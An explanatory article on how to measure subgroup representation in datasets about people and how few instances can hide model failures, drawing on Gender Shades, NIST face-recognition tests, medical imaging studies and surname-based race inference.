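# Subgroup representation in datasets about people: how to check it and how many instances are enough

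## What does it mean for a dataset to represent a subgroup?

Subgroup representation is how much data a dataset about people holds on each kind of person it concerns. Such datasets include patient records, questionnaire answers, photographs of faces and recordings of speech. Researchers use them to estimate facts about a population, and developers use them to build and check machine-learning models, which learn from examples how to make predictions. A dataset can hold millions of records but very few on some people, such as women over 75 from a small ethnic minority. Any conclusion about those women rests mostly on those few records.

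An *instance* is one record in a dataset, such as a patient, a photograph or a survey response. Several instances may come from one person, and twelve X-rays of one patient reveal less about patients in general than one X-ray from each of twelve patients. A *subgroup* consists of the people in a dataset who share a stated attribute or combination of attributes. An *intersectional subgroup* combines two or more attributes, such as women over 60.

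A subgroup's *population share* is the fraction of the target population that belongs to it, and its *dataset share* is the fraction of the dataset's instances that belongs to it. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) calls these the population prevalence and the allocation. If 2% of a country's adults belong to a minority and 50 of a dataset's 10,000 instances come from its members, the population share is 2% and the dataset share is 0.5%.

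The target population is the people the conclusions or the model will apply to, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, doctors use a program that reads X-rays, but the X-rays are of patients, so *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) would have the program's developers think first about patients.

### Three targets

People who call a dataset representative may mean any of three things. *Proportional representation* means that each subgroup's share of the dataset equals its share of the population. *Balance* means that all subgroups have equal shares of the dataset. *Coverage* means that every subgroup of interest has at least a chosen minimum number of instances. Suppose a dataset has room for 10,000 instances, the population consists of five subgroups, and the chosen minimum is 500.

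| Population share | Proportional representation | Balance | One way to reach coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6,000 | 2,000 | 5,700 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 12% | 1,200 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 6% | 600 | 2,000 | 600 |
| 2% | 200 | 2,000 | 500 |

The smallest subgroup gets 200 instances under proportional representation, 2,000 under balance and 500 under coverage. A dataset can be both proportional and balanced only when all subgroups are equally large in the population. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) notes this conflict. Collecting more data does not resolve it, because a proportional dataset keeps its proportions as it grows. Coverage is easier to reconcile with proportional representation, since a proportional dataset of 25,000 instances would contain 500 members of the 2% subgroup.

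Because exact balance is rare in practice, Shahbazi and colleagues describe a looser measure, the representation rate, which divides the smaller subgroup's count by the larger one's and compares the result with a threshold. In a dataset of 1,000 men and women in total, a threshold of 0.8 requires at least 445 women if women are the minority, while a coverage minimum of 100 requires only 100 of each. They regard the representation rate as the stronger guarantee, but it ignores absolute size, so a dataset of ten men and ten women counts as perfectly balanced even though it is almost useless for studying either group.

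Balance also becomes hard to achieve as the number of attributes grows. Two sexes, nine racial categories and three age bands make 54 intersectional subgroups, so 10,000 instances divided equally among them would leave about 185 in each. Under proportional representation, a racial group that makes up 0.9% of the population would have 90 instances, an average of 15 for each of the six combinations of sex and age.

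A pollster who wants a national average has good reason to prefer proportional representation, because the plain average of the sample then estimates the population average. Someone who wants to compare subgroups learns much more from a 201st member of the smallest subgroup than from a 6,000th member of the majority. Survey statisticians often serve both purposes by sampling small subgroups at a higher rate and then weighting the answers to match population shares. One US health survey oversampled Black, Hispanic and young adult respondents and used weights to correct for it.

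*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) compares proportional sampling with sampling for coverage, using models trained to predict income from US census survey data for California. Each sample had about 31,000 people. One reproduced the state's mix of age, sex and race. Another favoured people with unusual combinations of attributes, a way to seek coverage without naming any subgroup. When the models were tested on Californians, the proportional sample gave the lower average squared error, 0.7915 against 0.8321 (on the logarithm of income). The coverage sample gave the smaller disparity between predictions for White people (62.2% of the Californian data) and Native Americans (0.9%), at 0.1637 against 0.2401, where zero means no disparity. It also gave the smaller disparity on a second measure, which takes actual incomes into account. Neither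 measure is the error for Native Americans, so a smaller disparity need not mean better predictions for them. The coverage sample also did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico), where the mix of people differed from California's.

### The word "representative"

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the long history of this confusion of targets. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed that a partial survey could give an "approximate miniature" of a nation, which is proportional representation. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the idea to the sampling method instead of the sample. A representative method could produce a disproportionate sample, as long as the statistician knew each person's chance of selection and could correct for it. Machine learning inherited both senses and added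 more. Chasalow and Levy found that "representation bias" was used to mean a mismatch with the population, but also poor performance on small subgroups whose share of the sample exactly matches their share of the population.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard checked which sense researchers use by reading 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two large AI conferences in 2021. At NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, 66 of 108 papers appealed to coverage and 15 to a miniature of the population. At ICCV, a computer-vision conference, 27 of 32 appealed to coverage and 10 to a miniature. Twelve papers across the two simply asserted that their data were representative. But coverage here means variety of any kind, including variety of garments or mosquitoes, and seldom a minimum number of people. Usage has not settled since. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical data, groups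 variety, dataset size, level of detail and the balance of outcomes under "representativeness".

Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word *representative* "can rarely stand alone". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard ask dataset creators to state the target, the sampling method and the purpose. Bergman and colleagues ask them to specify what, whom and what period the dataset represents.

### Training data and test data

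A model learns from *training data*, and its developers then measure how well it works on *test data*, which it has not seen. If a subgroup has few instances in the training data, the model may not have enough examples to learn whatever is particular to those people. Having too few instances in the test data makes it hard for developers to detect that the model works poorly for the subgroup.

The hiding follows from arithmetic. Rolf and colleagues write a model's error over the whole population as a sum over subgroups:

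overall error = sum of (population share × error in that subgroup)

If a model errs on 5% of the majority and on 30% of a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population, its overall error is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30%, or 5.5%, which hides the subgroup's much higher error rate. A test set with the same proportions as the population can estimate the overall error accurately, but only 2% of its instances come from the subgroup, so it is poorly suited to finding the subgroup's problem unless it is very large.

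Training and testing also need different numbers of instances from a subgroup. Much of what a model learns about pneumonia from young patients' X-rays may hold for old patients too. But the simplest way to measure the error rate for women over 75 uses only X-rays of women over 75. A subgroup may therefore have enough instances for training but too few for testing, or the reverse if its patterns differ sharply from everyone else's.

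Counts are also only part of what a test needs. Bergman and colleagues imagine a program that detects hate speech in Portuguese wherever people speak it. A random sample of Portuguese text from the web would be mostly Brazilian and would miss words whose meaning changes between countries, such as "bicha", which means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful expressions as Brazil, a good test might need ten times as many Portuguese examples, although Brazil has far more people. Few dataset creators plan in this much detail. Bergman and colleagues examined 32 papers from a 2022 conference track on datasets and found that the dataset creators had explicitly considered groups of people when building the data in three of them.

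Training data that matches the population does not guarantee that a model works for everyone. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five image classifiers on HAM10000, a widely used collection of skin-lesion images. About 5% of its images show darker skin, close to the proportion they cite for the population the images came from. On images from Bogotá, all five classifiers detected cancer less well on darker skin than on lighter skin. They conclude that one should judge a model's predictions for each subgroup, not only the make-up of its data. The principle is sound, but their test had 167 images, which leaves few for each combination of skin tone and diagnosis.

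### Measuring a model on a small subgroup

Whether a subgroup is too small depends on what one wants to measure. The *error rate*, the fraction of instances on which a model gives the wrong answer, can mislead when the outcome is rare. For example, if a disease affects 5% of people, a test dataset with 200 members of a subgroup might include 10 who are ill. A model that labels everyone healthy would then have an error rate of only 5% but miss all 10.

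*Sensitivity*, also called the true positive rate, is the fraction of true cases that a model detects. The useless model above has a sensitivity of zero, while one that finds 8 of the 10 ill people has a sensitivity of 80%. The 190 healthy people do not affect this figure, so the sample size is effectively 10 rather than 200, and each additional missed case lowers sensitivity by ten percentage points.

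A *confidence interval* is a range, computed from a sample, that shows how uncertain an estimate is. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, which means that if they drew many samples and computed the range for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. Detecting 8 of 10 cases and detecting 80 of 100 both give an estimated detection rate of 80%. A standard method gives an interval of about 44% to 97% for the first and 71% to 87% for the second, so the smaller sample is compatible with a model that misses more than half of all cases.

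*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% for the majority and 80% for the subgroup. A conventional test with 10 ill people from the subgroup would detect that difference only about one time in eight, even if the majority's figure were known exactly. The other seven times, the analyst would report no significant difference, and a reader might take this as evidence of equal treatment.

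These ideas are reasons to doubt any minimum number of instances given without a purpose. Shahbazi and colleagues say that coverage thresholds depend on the application, but they also mention a rule of thumb of about 30 instances and another source's range of 20 to 50. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns computer-simulated survey respondents, gives 30 human respondents in a subgroup as an example of too few to support a strong claim in either direction. Thirty instances may be enough to notice that a subgroup exists and behaves oddly, but they are seldom enough to judge how well a model serves its members. The calculations for testing a model replace such rules of thumb with numbers based on a stated error.

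### Asking who is in the data

All of this requires knowing who is in the dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) did much to establish the habit of asking. It proposed that every dataset come with a document like the sheet that accompanies an electronic component. For data about people, one question is "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" If it does, the creators should describe how they identified the subpopulations and how each is distributed in the dataset. The stated reason is that users need this information to judge whether the data suit their task. The creators should also state how many instances there are, whether a sample is representative of the larger set, and how they checked.

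Gebru and colleagues cite medicine as a precedent. Clinical trials that lacked diversity had led to drugs that were more dangerous and less effective for some people, depending on their age, sex and race. In 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration promoted a plan to make trial results available by subpopulation.

Answers to the question vary widely. *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (2023), built from US census data, reports that its national dataset is 22% Black, 9% Asian and 10% Hispanic, among other groups. A reader can multiply these percentages by the total to get counts, but can't use percentages for single attributes to work out how many older Asian women the dataset includes. The *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), which documents a huge collection of text for training language models, states for several of its sources that the creators do not know how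 far the text identifies subpopulations, since nobody labelled the web pages with ages or ethnicities. For such material, *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) suggests using indirect signs such as pronouns, dialect or skin tone, many of which must be estimated by software.

Health researchers have examined this question in the most detail. *Healthsheet* (2022) adds the question of who assigned the categories, since a patient's own answer may differ from a clerk's impression. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations for documenting and using health data, developed with more than 350 people from 58 countries. It also reports that health datasets often record demographic attributes too poorly for anyone to assess representation.

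### Being counted and having a say

A dataset might pass all the tests above and still not benefit the people it describes. Chasalow and Levy recount how American life insurers in the 1880s charged Black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing census and other data that showed higher mortality. Activists won laws against the practice in several Northern states, arguing that mortality could change now that slavery had ended, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed. More or better data on Black Americans would not have addressed the second argument.

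Better sampling can reduce participation. From the 1860s the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer crop reporters, who were farmers chosen for their good judgement, and it kept up long relationships with them. Their estimates proved unreliable, and probability sampling eventually replaced the volunteer system. The new samples were more like the farming population, but the farmers in them were now sources of data for government planning and no longer had the standing of correspondents.

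Bergman and colleagues describe a "ladder of representation" that runs from exclusion through tokenism to control over one's own data, and they place mere presence in a test dataset near the bottom. Some communities may prefer to stay out, because being in a dataset usually means being watched. Predictive policing systems in the United States, for example, already over-represent Black communities, who have little power over how those systems work. Rolf and colleagues, who study dataset shares mathematically, accept these objections and call numerical inclusion "an imperfect proxy of representation". Counts can show whether a dataset has enough instances to learn from or to measure with, but not whether the people concerned agreed to the use or benefit from it.

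## What goes wrong when a subgroup is underrepresented?

A model can work worse for a subgroup that is underrepresented in its training data, and if the test data includes too few members of that subgroup, nobody may notice. Either problem can occur without the other. A model trained on a balanced set of faces may still fail on dark-skinned people because cameras expose dark skin badly, and a test with few dark-skinned people would not reveal the failure. A company with good test data may know how badly its model serves a minority that is underrepresented in the training data.

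### The lowest score an average can hide

Suppose a company reports that its program for reading chest X-rays has a sensitivity of 84%, but gives no separate figure for women. Just as Rolf and colleagues do for error rates, one can write the overall score as a weighted average of the score for women and the score for everyone else:

S_overall = x × S_subgroup + (1 − x) × S_rest

Here x is the subgroup's share. For a given overall score, the subgroup's score is lowest when the program makes no errors on anyone else, so that S_rest is 1. All the errors then fall on the subgroup, which means that 1 − S_overall = x × (1 − S_min). Rearranging gives the lowest possible score:

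S_min = 1 − (1 − S_overall) / x

If women make up 47% of cases (x = 0.47), a program with an overall sensitivity of 84% could have a sensitivity for women as low as S_min = 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. If a subgroup makes up 14% of cases (x = 0.14), the formula gives a negative number, so the lowest possible sensitivity is 0%. The program could miss every case in that subgroup, and a few elsewhere, and still reach 84%. A program can miss every case in a subgroup whenever the subgroup's share of cases is no larger than the overall error rate. Both examples come from *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), a review of radiology software.

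| Overall score | Share 47% | Share 14% | Share 5% | Share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 89% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 93% | 80% | 0% |

For sensitivity, x must be the subgroup's share of the true cases, not of all records, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who are ill. Walston and colleagues use the share of all patients, which is correct only if the disease is equally common in each subgroup. If women made up 47% of the patients but 30% of those who were ill, the lowest possible sensitivity for women would be 47%, not 66%. Accuracy counts every instance, so the share of all records is correct for accuracy.

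The formula gives a limit that a subgroup's real score is unlikely to reach, because a program is rarely perfect for everyone outside that subgroup. One more published figure narrows the range a great deal. If the company also reported a sensitivity of 90% for men, and women were 47% of the true cases, the sensitivity for women would have to be about 77%. The formula works only for scores that average over instances, so it does not apply to the *AUC*, a common measure in medicine. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one, and the two may come from different subgroups.

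### Gender Shades

The best-known case of an average hiding a failure involves commercial programs that guessed whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two benchmarks, shared test datasets that researchers used to compare face-analysis programs. They sorted the people in these datasets by skin type on a six-point dermatological scale, calling the first three types lighter and the last three darker.

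One benchmark, IJB-A, came from the US government and was meant to be geographically diverse, but 79.6% of its 500 people had lighter skin. In the other, Adience, 86.2% did. Only 22 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. If a program got five of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on darker-skinned women would run from about 10% to 43%.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, because these countries had many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the skin-type scale. The result was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company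 Face++, with these error rates:

| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Looking at one attribute at a time would have revealed only part of the problem. Microsoft's program had an error rate of 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. The benchmark included about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 26% for their error rate. This is far above the rate for lighter-skinned men, for whom the program made no errors in about 385 cases.

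The older benchmark, IJB-A, would also have made the programs look better overall. If we apply the error rates in the table to the mix of people in IJB-A, Microsoft's overall error rate falls from 6.3% to 2.2% and IBM's from 12.1% to 5.1%, even though the programs are the same.

Even if the African parliaments' photographs were of lower quality, that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African members, who included both skin groups and whose portraits were the most consistent in pose and lighting. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody else, while IBM's and Face++'s misclassified 33.1% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women. The set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so Microsoft's zero errors among them are compatible with a true error rate of around 10%.

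The audit could not show why the programs failed. Underrepresentation in the training data was a plausible guess, but none of the companies had described that data. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that skin colour itself may not have been the cause, since it may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

### The re-test

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through the three companies' programs again in August 2018. All three had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall error rate by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The gap in error rate between the best-served and worst-served subgroups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The companies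 narrowed these gaps without making their programs worse for lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's program had an overall error rate of 8.7%, but 31.4% for darker-skinned women. The figures for Kairos, a smaller company, were 6.6% and 22.5%. Neither program made any errors on lighter-skinned men. The high error rates for darker-skinned women suggest that being publicly named had pushed the first three companies to act. However, nobody had measured earlier versions of Amazon's or Kairos's programs, so their rates of improvement cannot be compared with those of the first three.

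IBM and Microsoft implied that more diverse training data had helped, but they did not publish enough detail for outsiders to separate the effect of new data from that of new methods. The programs may also have improved more on portraits like these than on faces in general. The error rate also depended heavily on which answers were counted. IBM reported a rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only answers in which its program had a confidence above 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%.

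### Face recognition today

Face *recognition*, or identifying whose face a photograph shows, is a different task from guessing gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of it. NIST (2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and announced that most of the algorithms performed differently across demographic groups.

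Face recognition has become much more accurate. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the scientist who presents NIST's tests, gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily. Accuracy still differs between groups, most of all for one kind of error.

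A recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A *false non-match* occurs when the algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person. A common cause is bad photography, such as too little light on a dark-skinned face. A *false match* occurs when the algorithm matches photographs of two different people. Even with perfect photographs, an algorithm can give higher scores to pairs of different people from one group than from another. Operators generally use one threshold for everyone, so the first group has more false matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names underrepresentation in the training images as one possible cause.

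In Grother's results for men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of different men born in Poland but about 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, a rate about 15 times as high. An average over all countries would hide this difference. A small test would hide it too, because at a rate of 1 in 24,000, a test needs 240,000 pairs of photographs to expect ten false matches.

The differences between groups can be larger when police or border officers search for a face in a large database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes an algorithm that produced false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so large differences are not inevitable.

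Part of the factor of 200 may come from the makeup of the database, which held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women. A search for an East Asian woman therefore had more chances to hit a similar-looking stranger. But the database held only 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which explains a small part of the difference if false alarms rise in proportion to the number of women in the group. NIST also points to a rate about 19 times as high for West African women, even though the database held fewer than 11,000 of them, which should have reduced false alarms.

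False matches have contributed to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Algorithms were only part of the cause. In Christopher Gatlin's case, police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, which more balanced training data would not have made usable. They arrested him without corroborating evidence, and he spent 17 months in custody.

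### How unbalanced training data can harm a subgroup

Most training methods adjust a model to reduce its average error on the training data. Suppose 95% of the instances come from a majority and 5% from a minority, and a change to the model would lower the majority's error rate by one percentage point but raise the minority's by ten. The average error would fall by 0.45 points (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10), so training would tend to make the change. If the groups were equal in size, the same change would raise the average error by 4.5 points, and training would tend not to make it. Separately, the model has fewer examples of the minority to learn from.

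An experiment can isolate these effects, which audits of finished products cannot do, by training the same kind of model on datasets with different mixes of people. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used two public collections of chest X-rays, one with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and the other with 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, to build training sets in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They trained three designs of neural network to recognise chest conditions such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), repeated the training on different splits of the data, and measured the AUC separately for male and female patients.

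Models trained on X-rays from only one sex consistently did worse on the other. This happened whichever sex was left out, so the cause was not simply that women's X-rays are harder to read. Even when one sex supplied 25% of the training images, the average AUC for that sex across all the conditions was significantly lower than with a balanced training set.

The experiment is good evidence that the make-up of training data can cause unequal performance. It is weaker evidence of how large the inequality will be in practice, because few hospitals would train a model on one sex alone, and some later X-ray studies found that the sex ratio had little effect. Another weakness is that some disease labels in both collections are wrong, in the test data as well as the training data, because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports.

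### Conclusions about people in general

Scientists can make the same mistake without building a model, by drawing a conclusion about people in general from one kind of person. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in men and by 2 in women, a trial in which 90% of the participants are men would show an average reduction of 9.2 points. The average in a population with equal numbers of men and women would be 6. Enrolling ten times as many participants in the same proportions would narrow the confidence interval around 9.2 without moving the estimate toward 6.

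*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's population. It also describes cases in which other populations gave different results, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were barely affected. Researchers who had tested only Americans could easily have mistaken the strength of the illusion for a fixed property of human vision. Many other findings may well hold everywhere, but samples from a single society cannot establish which ones do.

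In genetics, the skew affects patients through *polygenic scores*, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait or the risk of a disease. Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019) reported in *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* that about 79% of participants in the underlying studies were of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population. Across 17 traits, scores derived from European data were about 4.5 times less accurate for people of African ancestry than for Europeans. Part of the reason is that most variants in a score do not cause the trait but tend to be inherited with one that does. These inheritance patterns differ between populations, so a variant that is a useful marker in Europeans may be a poor predictor in people of African ancestry, however many Europeans the study includes.

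## Which subgroups should be counted, and how is membership known?

Buolamwini and Gebru could report an error rate for darker-skinned women only because they had chosen to compare people by skin type and gender, and had then labelled each portrait. Counting subgroups always requires both steps. The choice of attributes determines which failures can be found. Labelling errors can make a subgroup look larger or smaller than it is, and can make a system look more or less accurate for that subgroup than it is.

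### Choosing the subgroups

Many organisations take their list of subgroups from the law. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, mostly technology companies, about checking products for bias. Those who worked on hiring software often used the categories on US employment forms. One considered these categories, six for race and two for gender, out of date. Others had found that a product worked badly for some group outside the official list, and their company's policy team had asked why they were testing for it. A substantial minority had set such work aside.

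A better starting point is what people already know about the thing being measured. Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025), in *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, compared people by sex, age and education for models that predict diabetes and heart disease, because they wanted attributes linked to known differences in health. For a program that transcribes speech, accent would matter more than education. The relevant attributes also depend on where the people affected live. One of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees thought their company's approach was very US-centric, with only a rudimentary idea of which attributes would be relevant elsewhere.

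Consultation can reveal groups that no list includes. Some interviewees used written feedback from clients and users to learn which people their systems served badly, although people who have given up on a product rarely send feedback. Others tested for gender because it was the attribute they had data on.

Even a short list of attributes produces many intersectional subgroups, or cells. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and four regions make 2 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 240 cells, so a dataset of 10,000 instances has an average of about 42 per cell, and the smallest cells have far fewer. Suppose an ethnic group makes up 2% of the population, an age band 8% and a region 10%. If these attributes are unrelated, a proportional dataset of 10,000 would include on average 0.8 women who belong to all three. Including subgroups that leave some attributes open, such as women of any age or ethnic group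 in one region, raises the total from 240 to 629.

Nobody can examine every possible subgroup with equal care. Díaz and colleagues advise starting with the most general questions and moving to specific combinations only where there is a reason to.

### What broad categories hide

Small subgroups are usually merged to avoid tiny cells, but a merged category can hide large differences. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. They divided four broad racial categories into 26 narrower groups and tested five scores that predict outcomes such as admission to hospital. Performance often varied more within a broad category than between the four. For example, the scores based on machine learning performed worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole.

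Part of that variation comes from differences in how common the outcome is. The measure that was lower for Brazilian patients tends to fall when an outcome is rarer, even if the model ranks patients equally well. The AUC does not have this problem, and on it the narrower groups within the Asian, Hispanic and White categories did not differ significantly from their category in predictions of admission. But rates of false alarms and missed cases did differ significantly within all four categories.

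The American Heart Association's heart-risk equations show the same effect. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) compared predicted with actual disease in 361,778 Californian patients. It summarised the match as a slope, where 1 is ideal and a lower figure means the equations overestimate risk. The slope was 0.84 for Asian patients overall, but 0.99 for Asian Indian patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients. Opposite errors can also cancel out when groups are combined, as Asian adults and Pacific Islanders often are in US datasets. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* reports that the equations generally overestimated risk for Asian adults and underestimated it for Pacific Islanders.

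Narrow categories may contain too few people for precise estimates. Yan and colleagues had 861 Puerto Rican patients, of whom 44 developed heart disease, and the 95% confidence interval for their slope ran from 0.54 to 1.36, which is compatible with serious error in either direction. They merged groups of fewer than 200 people, and half of all their Hispanic patients ended up as "other Hispanic". In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), the "other" category for one collection of hospital records includes Asian patients, Hispanic patients and people who declined to answer. A poor result for that category would not show which of these groups the model fails.

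Narrow categories are not always best for training. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022), fairness methods that used more than ten Asian and Pacific Islander groups did not always produce the smallest differences between those groups. Recording narrow categories still makes sense because an analyst can merge them later but cannot split broad ones.

### Asking people

Researchers usually treat self-reports as the standard for race, ethnicity and gender, and some image datasets, such as Sony's FHIBE, do too. But the answer depends on who is asked and how. For *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) asked the families of 561 children at a US hospital system about the children's race and ethnicity. The hospital's records matched the families' answers for about three-quarters of the children, but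 identified only 35% of those with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

The smallest groups can almost disappear from the records in this way. Families described 42 of the children as American Indian or Alaska Native, always along with another identity, while the records showed six. Much of the difference may come from the questions, because the survey asked a follow-up about heritage that registration staff sometimes skipped. Within families, 18 of 96 teenagers answered differently from their caregiver, though often one answer was just more precise.

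Hospital records are even less reliable if clerks judge race by looking at patients. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* describes this practice and cites a comparison in which records correctly identified 70.9% of patients who called themselves Black and 83.8% of those who called themselves Hispanic.

Many people also decline to answer. One person interviewed by Andrus and colleagues said that US financial firms may collect demographic data through optional surveys, but that response rates are extremely low.

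### Judging skin tone

Photographs rarely come with the subject's self-description, so researchers often ask annotators to label what they see, such as skin tone. Buolamwini and Gebru used the six-point *Fitzpatrick* scale, which was designed to measure how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The newer *Monk* scale has ten tones and describes how skin looks.

Annotators often disagree about a person's exact skin tone. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, had three people label photographs of 1,000 individuals on the Monk scale. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. A count of everyone from tone 7 to tone 10 is therefore much more reliable than a count of people with exactly tone 7, because most disagreements would not move a person across the boundary. Lighting can cause larger errors.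 Matias and colleagues warn that intense light may make someone with the darkest tone look like a 3.

Annotators sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that photographers tended to judge the skin as it appeared in the image, while some dermatologists tried to work out the tone of skin not exposed to the sun. The photographers' approach suits a test of whether a program can handle dark images, and the dermatologists' suits a study of sun damage. Context also affects agreement, as in *Skin Deep* (2023), where annotators agreed more when they saw a whole face than when they saw only a patch of skin.

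### Guessing from names and addresses

US lenders and regulators often infer race with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The first factor is the fraction of people with that surname who belong to the race. The second is the fraction of all people of that race who live in the area. One multiplies the two for each race, then scales the results to add up to 1. For a person named Diaz in one Californian postal code, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives an 81% probability of being Hispanic and 13% of being White. A common variant also uses first names.

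In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) applied that variant to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register to vote. They gave each voter the most probable label.

| | Self-reported | Inferred | Fraction of self-reported members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 1,307,952 | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 379,681 | 65% |
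| Hispanic | 93,774 | 100,668 | 79% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 26,848 | 57% |
| Other | 54,639 | 36,709 | 13% |

The labels were right for 81% of voters overall, mainly because most voters were White. The method missed about 19,000 Hispanic voters and wrongly labelled about 26,000 others as Hispanic. These errors largely cancelled out, so the inferred number of Hispanic voters was only 7% too high.

The errors also depend on sex. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, compared inferred with self-reported race for more than 38 million voters in six US states. The method correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. A major reason is that many women take their husband's surname. The method was right for 13.5% of Asian women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared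 it with a partner of another race. Using their earlier surnames raised this to 40.1%.

These errors do not average out, because women who marry men of another race often differ from other women of their own race. Asian women with White partners, for example, were less likely to register as Democrats than those with Asian partners. Dasanaike derives the resulting error in an average for women of one race:

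bias = m(1 − m)(a_o − a_m) / [m × a_m + (1 − m) × a_o] × δ

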